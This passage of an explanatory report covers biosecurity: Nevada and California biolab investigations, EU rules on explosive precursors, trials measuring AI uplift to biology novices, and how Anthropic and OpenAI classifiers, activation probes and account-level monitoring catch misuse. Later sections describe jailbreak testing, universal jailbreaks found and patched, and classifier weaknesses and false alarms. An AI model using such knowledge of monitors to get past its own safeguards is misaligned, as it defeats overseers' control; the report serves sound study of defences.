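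In Las Vegas, investigators did keep the evidence. They took 1,266 samples from the garage, and an FBI laboratory tested 15 of them for signs of weaponisation. It found only influenza A and B. KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* reports that genetic sequencing showed these were older, unengineered strains, and that most of the items were consistent with parts for medical test kits. Christopher Delzotto, the head of the FBI in Nevada, said there was no sign of a continuing threat to public health, but also no legitimate reason to keep such materials in a private home. In May the Las Vegas police were arranging for other laboratories to test more samples.

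Several of the more alarming claims remain allegations. Investigators have not shown that the garage made the cleaner ill. Delzotto told the Nevada commission that Zhu's companies had received millions of dollars from Chinese state-run entities, but no jury has ruled on whether the Chinese government was involved in the laboratories. Zhu's lawyer denies that his client was involved in any laboratory at the house. Federal prosecutors dropped a firearms charge against the property manager in May, according to NBC News Las Vegas' *Feds drop case against man arrested in Las Vegas biolab investigation*. KTNV reported that he still faced a county charge of improperly disposing of hazardous waste.

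### How the EU controls everyday chemicals

Explosives raise a similar problem, because some household products contain ingredients for homemade bombs. The European Union addresses this through Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, which replaced a weaker 2013 law and has applied since February 2021. The regulation allows most trade in these chemicals to continue but makes sellers responsible for noticing suspicious buyers.

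The regulation bars members of the public from buying, possessing or using some of the chemicals it lists above a set concentration. A member state may license individuals to have somewhat stronger versions, after considering why they need the chemical, how they will store it and whether they have a criminal record. Businesses and farmers can buy restricted products for their work, but the seller has to check who they are and what they intend to do with them. Members of the public can buy the other listed chemicals without a licence.

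Sellers of any listed chemical must report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours, even if they refuse the sale. Online marketplaces have the same duty. The regulation describes behaviour that should raise suspicion, such as being vague about the intended use or wanting an unusual amount for a private customer. Sellers must also report significant thefts and disappearances, which matter because a thief avoids the scrutiny a buyer would face.

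In the preamble, the EU concluded that the 2013 law had helped to reduce the threat but needed strengthening. The newer version removed an option that let some states register buyers instead of licensing them, and required the European Commission to evaluate the result by February 2026. Any such evaluation is difficult because nobody can count the bombs the law prevented. Reports from shops are easier to count, but their number can rise either because more buyers are acting suspiciously or because more shop assistants have had training.

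### Why biology has no equivalent list

The EU's approach works as well as it does because chemists know which substances matter, and a product's strength is easy to measure and print on a label. Biology has no equivalent measure. Organisms reproduce, so the amount someone buys is much less informative than it is for a chemical. A species name may not be very informative either. *E. coli*, one of the names on the Reedley labels, includes strains that live harmlessly in the human gut and strains that can kill.

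The equipment is even less distinctive. Freezers, centrifuges and safety cabinets are standard in hospitals and universities, so a rule that flagged every sale would mostly flag those institutions. Some material is also not bought from shops. More than 400 of the Las Vegas samples appeared to have come from people, and some carried personal details linked to local medical facilities. Investigators are still trying to find out how the samples got into the garage.

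A list of common products with dangerous biological uses would also raise Szilard's dilemma. The EU largely avoids this dilemma with homemade explosives because their ingredients are already widely known.

### What an AI watching purchases would add

An AI system could do some of what the EU asks of shop assistants, much faster and without lapses in attention. If sellers shared their data, it could detect when one person placed modest orders with several of them. Software could easily flag an order like the one in Cologne, since few private customers would want so much of that product. But small businesses and hobbyists also place strange orders, and because real plots are so rare, most alerts would concern people like them.

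The US laboratories would have been much harder to find from purchases. A company that sells medical tests has an obvious reason to buy freezers and laboratory supplies. In Las Vegas there may have been no relevant purchase, because much of the equipment had very likely come from Reedley. The problem in both places was that nobody had a licence and the materials were in the wrong kind of building. An AI that compared company records, property records and laboratory licences might have led inspectors to the Las Vegas house in 2023. This seems a better use of AI than monitoring everyone's purchases, partly because it could start with a person the authorities were already investigating.

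Purchases are also weak evidence of a buyer's ability. In February 2026 a 23-year-old man crashed his car through the fence of an electricity facility near Boulder City, Nevada, and died there. The Nevada minutes record that police found explosive components in his hotel room, and that investigators thought he lacked the knowledge to use them effectively. A monitor with access only to his orders could not have distinguished him from someone more competent.

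Harper and the cleaner had information that no sales record contains. The cleaner could smell the garage, and she connected her illness with being inside it. Harper had the authority to ask to come in, and although she was not looking for pathogens, she could see that the room did not match any permitted use of the building. She was also still in her job three years later, when the cleaner needed someone who would take the story seriously. The answer to Bostrom's question about how visible the preparations are therefore depends partly on whether anyone has a reason to visit.

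Tips have serious weaknesses too. The cleaner reported her illness about nine months after it happened, which would be far too late if someone were preparing an attack. People can also misread what they see. In July 2026 police, FBI agents and firefighters went to a home in Irvine, California, where an 18-year-old graduate was doing experiments. Silva (2026), in *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid*, describes the work as independent cancer research and reports that the family's lawyer called the affair a misunderstanding over legal chemicals. *Law Enforcement Investigate Teen's Experiments in Irvine Again* (2026) reports that an earlier investigation, in February, had involved the family's landlord. If the lawyer is right, two investigations in five months disrupted the life of a graduate who had done nothing illegal.

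## Trials that measure how much AI helps novices with biology

Investigators thought the man who died near Boulder City did not know how to use the explosive components he had bought effectively. Someone who wants to misuse biology might also lack knowledge that an AI model could supply. Researchers measure this help in uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI model with similar people who have only the internet. In the trials published so far, novices with AI did much better on biology problems at a computer, but only a little better, if at all, in a laboratory. Most of those trials used models from 2025, and newer models are more capable.

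### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first decide whom they are worried about and recruit people with similar skills. Most have chosen novices, often students with little laboratory experience. They then randomly assign each person to one of two groups. Both groups can use ordinary websites, but only one can use AI. If people chose their own group, the most motivated or skilled might choose AI, and researchers could mistake the effect of their motivation or skill for the effect of AI.

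The tasks have to resemble dangerous work without being dangerous. Researchers use written questions, computer problems, planning exercises or harmless laboratory procedures that require similar skills. Ideally, the people who score the results do not know which group produced them. Researchers can also register their main measure in advance, so they cannot pick the best-looking result afterwards.

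Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed without AI and 15 of 100 succeed with it. The AI may have raised the success rate by half, but a gap of that size also appears fairly often by chance. A result that is not statistically significant therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference, since the trial may have been too small to detect an effect.

### Large gains at a computer

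In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English or philosophy, and they alternated between working with and without AI over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and typically did one long task each. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

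Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high as without it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three problem sets that had expert scores.

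The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49.2%, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. The novices evidently failed to get, or to accept, many of the correct answers the models could give.

AI gave novices no advantage on a long virology design task. They scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. The organisers had given both groups the most important scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where AI would have helped most. If they are right, a model that refuses to answer gives little protection against someone who already has the right document. The result is only weak evidence, however, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

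Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. That conclusion seems too strong, because the participants were answering test questions and the figure comes from their own comments. Someone who asked openly for help with a weapon might get a different response.

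### Smaller gains in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology attempted a common, harmless procedure with bacteria that takes about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without.

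These numbers are consistent with real uplift, but they are too small to establish it. If AI made no difference, at least three of the four first-time successes would still fall in the AI group by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. When they tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and sound, it kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but users said its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that researchers running future studies record in detail where people struggle and worry less about statistical significance. This is reasonable for a study of ten people, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs a rough idea of the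 effect's size.

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The participants were 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, who spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and ran without safety classifiers.

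The five tasks represented the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, and the participants worked with a harmless stand-in. They had to measure liquids accurately, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure genetic material. The main measure was whether they completed the middle three tasks. Two couriers who did no scoring collected the samples and shuffled those from both groups together, so the scorers could not tell who had used AI.

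Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. They also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

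Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but it does not rule out a modest benefit.

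The organisers planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The trial also provides little evidence about someone working at home with ordinary materials. Participants had a stocked laboratory and an inventory to choose from, so they never had to buy equipment, improvise or hide what they were doing. AI might help with some of those problems, but the trial did not test that.

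Participants with AI sent an average of 23 messages a day, which would come to nearly 900 over 39 sessions. This is encouraging for monitoring because a real novice who needed this much help would leave a long record for a monitor to examine. An expert might need to ask only a few questions.

### Why the gains shrink at the bench

The computer study and the Active Site trial used many of the same models, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the AI. A laboratory project fails if any essential step fails. If AI made nine of ten steps certain to work but left the tenth with a 5% chance, the project would still fail 95% of the time. On a written test, the same person would get credit for nearly everything.

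Novices also struggle to recognise bad advice. In the computer study, people using AI were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely confident. A mistake that would lose one mark in a test can waste days of work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues add that experts usually write the test questions, in precise technical language. A novice may not know enough to ask such a question or the right follow-up.

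Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could analyse images. However, people who uploaded more pictures or used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells.

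The models were also wrong more often than the original results suggested. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original trial had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials for the DNA task, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. In their final attempts, only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method. Only 12 finished the task, so a lack of practical skill seems to explain fewer of the failures than it first appeared to.

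If only those 29 had a real chance of succeeding, the success rate for the practical part was 41%, not 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper estimate, since the people with bad plans might have failed even with good ones. Those with good plans may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, nearly half of the supposedly well-prepared group made an error that a better model could have corrected at a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and they think a new trial could find more uplift.

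### What has changed since 2025

The Active Site trial was partly out of date before it ended. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the last session, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted four major releases during the trial. Developers had released more models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026.

SecureBio combines the results of several biology tests into one score, the Bio Capabilities Index, and reports that the score has kept rising from one generation of models to the next. Developers have also begun to test other abilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked models to predict the outcomes of unpublished experiments. In another test, GPT-6.2 Astra tried to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on its own, using harmless organisms. If a model can do more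 of the work itself, a novice's knowledge of what to ask matters less, and a trial based on conversations could underestimate how much the model helps.

There is little newer evidence from human participants. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial that asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus with either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The result was not statistically significant, and one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score. The trial was meant to test whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already available, so it did not measure how much either model helps compared with using the internet alone. The participants did no laboratory work, though Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

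The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large laboratory study that the Forum is funding with Sentinel Bio. This appears to be the Active Site trial, which both organisations helped to fund, rather than a newer study.

### When a threshold may have been crossed

Several large AI developers have promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. To keep that promise, they have to define the level and decide what evidence is enough to show that a model has reached it.

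Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights set out a method for measuring how much AI helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). In biology, they define a non-expert as someone who has passed at least one relevant college course but has not completed a degree in the field. Participants write plans for hypothetical attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts who do not know which participants used AI then judge whether each plan is accurate, complete and likely to work.

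Some participants have AI from the start, some never have it, and others write a plan without it and revise it with AI the next day. This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. AI crosses the threshold only if the improvement over ordinary internet search is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

When Gupta and colleagues applied the method before a model's release, the experts sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's instructions. But the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. So a model can give excellent instructions without making its users' plans much better than the plans of people using a search engine. The method excludes trained biologists and measures only written plans, and a good plan does not guarantee success in a laboratory.

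Developers used to be able to argue that a model was probably not dangerous if it did worse than experts on biology questions. METR points out that models now outperform experts on most of these tests, so the argument no longer works. But a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, and some companies have responded by treating uncertainty as a reason for caution. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. A few weeks later, Anthropic said when it released Claude Opus 4.6 that it was not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into the real world.

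By September 2026, Anthropic was also less confident that its models could not meaningfully help skilled users with dangerous biological research. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company says that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were "well below the threshold" for giving such help, but that for its current models "we cannot make that same assurance". It has therefore put stronger safeguards on recent models, including Claude Fable 5.

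This claim means only that Anthropic can no longer show that the new models are safe in this respect, not that they are dangerous. The novice trials cannot settle the question because they did not include the skilled users Anthropic is worried about.

### Whether to wait for proof

Sceptics argue that a lack of knowledge may not be what prevents biological attacks. Transformer notes that US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, and says this makes it hard to know whether knowledge is the real barrier.

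This is a good reason to doubt that every gain in test scores brings a similar gain in danger. It is less reassuring about the few people who already want to cause mass harm, because skill may be what they lack. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about novices, but the best laboratory evidence is about novices. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success in original research is harder to define.

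Sceptics also point to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Chan and colleagues still regard it as a significant barrier for non-experts. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks but need years to develop the judgment to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills.

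The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, which surprised the organisers and supports Jia and colleagues. But hardly anyone in either group completed all three core tasks, even in a well-equipped laboratory, so learning individual skills is far from enough to finish a project.

The strongest argument against waiting for trial results before building safeguards is that both take a long time. METR says the Active Site trial took four people more than a year to set up and cost $1.9 million. Safeguards also take months to develop. A company that started work on them only after a trial had found a large effect would have to leave a dangerous model in use or delay its release. METR therefore recommends building safeguards early and running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper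 tests are still informative.

It is also unclear how large an uplift a future trial would have to find to indicate danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is a guess, but it suggests that even a large uplift in the lab would raise estimated risk by a smaller factor.

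Safeguards introduced early may turn out to be unnecessary yet still block legitimate scientists. METR replies that early use gives developers time to reduce these false positives before the safeguards become essential. It accepts that somewhat higher risk may be tolerable for a few months between trials, provided the company can tighten the safeguards afterwards. A company cannot tighten the safeguards on a model that people have already downloaded.

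## Classifiers that watch biology conversations at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards whenever it needs to. Anthropic and OpenAI rely heavily on classifiers, which read biology conversations as they happen and can stop an answer partway through. By 2026 these classifiers cost little to run, and professional testers found them hard to trick. They are much better at blocking dangerous answers than at identifying dangerous people, because nearly everyone who asks a model about biology is harmless.

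### From written rules to a human reviewer

The process starts with a document that sets out what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, and OpenAI's is a taxonomy of biological content. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, describes the taxonomy as a traffic light. Red covers weapons assistance that has no legitimate purpose, yellow covers practical help that a vaccine researcher might need as much as an attacker, and green covers ordinary scientific explanations.

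Developers then need examples of permitted and forbidden conversations. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples, which language models write by following the constitution. Because the classifier learns from the examples, it can learn a slightly different rule from the written one. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained a model to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and it also began to flag chemical dangers and misinformation. Further training in following ordinary instructions largely corrected this. In biology, a classifier trained to flag conversations about weapons could similarly begin to flag conversations about pathogens in general.

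The finished classifier reads the user's question and then the answer, piece by piece, as the model writes it. Anthropic's first version judged questions and answers separately. But some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question, so the company switched to an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in the new version, which cost about 50% more to run.

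Companies save computing time by having a lightweight check read everything first and send anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images, whose first layer quickly discarded most of the negative examples. The first check can be oversensitive because its false alarms use some extra computing time but do not block anyone.

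If the second check confirms the danger, the system blocks the answer. Claude Fable 5 instead passes the request to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Fallbacks annoy harmless users less than refusals do, so the company can tolerate more fallbacks than refusals.

Slower systems then examine stored conversations and the behaviour of whole accounts. They can find patterns that no single message shows, and they send the most worrying accounts to human reviewers. For ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that can browse the web and run code, OpenAI used reviewers with expertise in biological threats. OpenAI said it would ban users who tried to create such a threat and might notify the police in extreme cases.

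### How a probe works

The check that needs the least computation is a probe, a small classifier that looks for a pattern in numbers the language model has already produced. As the model processes text, each of its layers represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activations partly reflect what the text is about.

To build one, developers run many harmful and harmless conversations through the model and record the activations. The probe learns a weight for each number. For a new token, it multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

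probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts any total to a number between 0 and 1.

A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model already calculates. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

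Training a probe is complicated because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe scores the conversation token by token. A harmful conversation may begin with several harmless sentences. If training penalized the probe for scoring those sentences as harmless, it would learn to flag harmless openings in other conversations. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word could not trigger it.

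Averaging did not entirely solve the problem. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes still gave too much weight to a few technical terms that legitimate experts and attackers both use. Their version raises an alarm only when several passages look harmful. At a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, they report a 35.55% gain in the detection rate over strong earlier probes. They tested it on fairly small open-weight models, and a false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for a company with millions of users.

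A probe may also narrow the knowledge gap between a trusted monitor and a stronger model, because it uses the stronger model's representation of the text. But like other classifiers, it can't be trained on examples of undiscovered dangers.

### From a short list to almost all of biology

Anthropic's researchers described their first constitutional classifiers in January 2025, and the company used later versions to guard Claude Opus 4. At that stage the classifiers blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. They were part of a package of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the package also includes rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, manual vetting of users who are exempt from the classifiers, and controls against theft of the model.

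OpenAI was developing a similar system. In April 2025 it introduced a monitor for its o3 and o4-mini models that blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in a test, according to Nerdschalk. In July it introduced safeguards for ChatGPT Agent, which used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and a reasoning model that then classified each answer using the taxonomy. The system covered all of Agent's traffic, including exchanges with other software.

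OpenAI expected that anyone trying to cause severe harm would have to keep asking questions for weeks or months, so it worried more about users who kept coming back than about one dangerous answer getting through. The heavy use of AI in the Active Site trial supports this expectation for novices, but not for experts.

To test the whole process, OpenAI sent two days of its testers' conversations through its review system. Every active tester ended up in the queue for high-risk cases, and staff banned them all. This is a good result, but the testers were trying to get dangerous answers. A real attacker who asked a few careful questions among many ordinary ones would be harder to find.

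Anthropic greatly widened its restrictions when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it no longer trusted the narrow list because it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

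In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it sets classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these requests a safety margin. The post is mainly about cybersecurity, where Anthropic had just retrained a classifier to close a weakness that Amazon researchers had found. The new version blocked the technique that exploited this weakness in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests.

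In August the company narrowed the biology restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Fallbacks on biology questions dropped by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test or help with homework, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, which made the model unsuitable for professional research.

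Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an expanded version of the company's earlier two-stage design, in which classifiers read activations and can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. The monitor also blocks some legitimate but risky laboratory help for the general public. If an account looks dangerous, OpenAI can move it to a stricter setting.

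A very broad classifier is a reasonable way to block answers but a poor way to find attackers. When Fable 5 fell back on nearly every biology question, Anthropic could infer little more from a fallback than that the user had asked about biology. The company needed a narrower check or a longer record to learn anything about the user's intentions.

### What the published figures measure

The companies have published many performance figures, but they come from very different tests.

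| Date | System | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | First classifiers, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) | 5,000 random conversations on Claude.ai | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points; computing costs rose by 23.7% |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's topic classifier for ChatGPT Agent | Sample resembling actual use, with synthetic labels | Found 96.0% of biology content; 73.7% of its flags were correct |
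| July 2025 | OpenAI's reasoning monitor for ChatGPT Agent | Deliberately hard cases, which biology experts labelled | Found 83.8% of risky content; 64.7% of its flags were correct |
| December 2025 | Probe and classifier, from Cunningham and colleagues | One month of actual use of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flagged 0.05% of traffic |
| January 2026 | Probe alone, from Cunningham and colleagues | About 7,000 exchanges in which testers sought dangerous information | About 1.4% of attacks succeeded |
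| June 2026 | All of Fable 5's classifiers, from Anthropic | Early use | Triggered in under 5% of sessions, on all restricted topics |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra's own refusals, from OpenAI | Synthetic, tester and user prompts | 99.8% of responses to the most severe prompts were safe; the model did not over-refuse on 97.8% of benign ones |

The increase of 0.38 points in January 2025 comes from only 19 extra refusals among 5,000 conversations, so it is a rough estimate. The 0.05% figure is more precise but covers all of Sonnet 4.5's traffic, much of which has nothing to do with biology. The share would almost certainly be higher among biology conversations alone.

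OpenAI's two detection rates for ChatGPT Agent, 96.0% and 83.8%, cannot be multiplied to show that the whole system catches about 80% of dangerous content. The first is the rate for detecting biology of any kind, and the second comes from cases that OpenAI chose partly because an earlier monitor had missed them. The system would probably do better on ordinary dangerous requests, but might do worse against someone with a new technique.

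The fall in compute use is easier to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues compared the compute used by four designs, setting the older system at 100. Reading questions and answers together raised the figure to 150, and adding a first classifier that needs little compute lowered it to 27.8. Replacing that first classifier with a probe lowered it to 3.5. The final design refused slightly more traffic than the previous two (0.050%, compared with 0.038% and 0.036%), but testers found fewer serious weaknesses in it per attempt.

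The testers were looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get past a model's safeguards. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, works on a wide range of dangerous questions. Testers spent about 1,700 hours testing Anthropic's final design and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. Four private organisations found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

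These results are good evidence that an amateur would have trouble getting past the current systems, but they don't measure how often the systems detect real attackers. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a classifier that did as well in daily use as in its tests would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that people have 10 million biology conversations with a model, 10 of them malicious. A classifier that detects 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones would raise, on average, 9.5 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 0.2% of its alarms would be real.

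The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Here *b* is the base rate (one in a million in the example), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. With a base rate this low, improving the detection rate hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. If the classifier caught all 10 malicious conversations, still only 0.2% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten, with detection still at 95%, would raise that share to about 1.9%.

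The company could instead add a second check that reads only the flagged conversations. Suppose it removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones. That leaves about 50 false alarms and 8.6 true ones, so about 15% of the remaining alarms are real. In the formula, the second check multiplies *d* by 0.90 and *f* by 0.01.

The second check greatly reduces the time needed to review alarms. If each alarm took ten minutes, reviewing the original 5,000 would take more than 800 hours, while reviewing the remaining 59 would take about ten. On average, adding the second check means missing one more attempt. The two checks together catch about 86% of the malicious conversations, and the second cannot recover any that the first missed.

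This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. It has to clear 99% of the harmless conversations that the first check wrongly flagged, which is much harder than clearing 99% of ordinary conversations. For example, a virologist's question about a dangerous pathogen might trigger both checks. If the second check cleared only half of the false alarms, about 2,500 would remain and only 0.3% of alarms would be real. If it made the same mistakes as the first, all 5,000 would remain.

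Two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though all of them were trained on similar data. Combining the probe and the classifier also worked better than using either one alone. OpenAI also tries to "decorrelate" its safeguards by training its models' refusals separately from its classifiers.

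In Anthropic's December 2025 test, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, which cleared about 99% of what it received, leaving 0.05% of all traffic flagged. Most of the cleared traffic was probably easy to clear, because the probe was deliberately oversensitive. The invented example uses the same 0.05% rate, which Anthropic's system reached only after both stages. The extra check in the example would therefore be a third stage, and it would have to remove 99% of the false alarms that had passed the first two.

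A check is more likely to make different mistakes if it uses different information, such as the user's employer or earlier conversations. For example, if a harmless user has 20 biology conversations, each with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about one such user in 100 would trigger at least one alarm. If the alarms were independent, only about one in 21,000 would trigger two or more, so a second alarm would be much stronger evidence than the first. But false alarms are not independent. A scientist who works on a dangerous virus might trigger one every day, so the company would still need to know who its users are.

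### Storing conversations to find patterns

A company can find such patterns only if it keeps some record of what people wrote. Many businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which an AI company does not store their questions or the answers. These agreements suit banks, hospitals and law firms that handle confidential information.

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring businesses to let it keep their conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. If the automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires the company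 to keep it. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

Businesses objected because they found it difficult to use the models with sensitive information, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). OpenAI saw an opportunity and in August previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which Axios contrasted with Anthropic's rule in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

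OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the customer can keep the conversations on its own computers or store them with OpenAI under an encryption key that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related conversations. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert but cannot read the text. The customer sees the full alert and can share the conversation if it wants to appeal.

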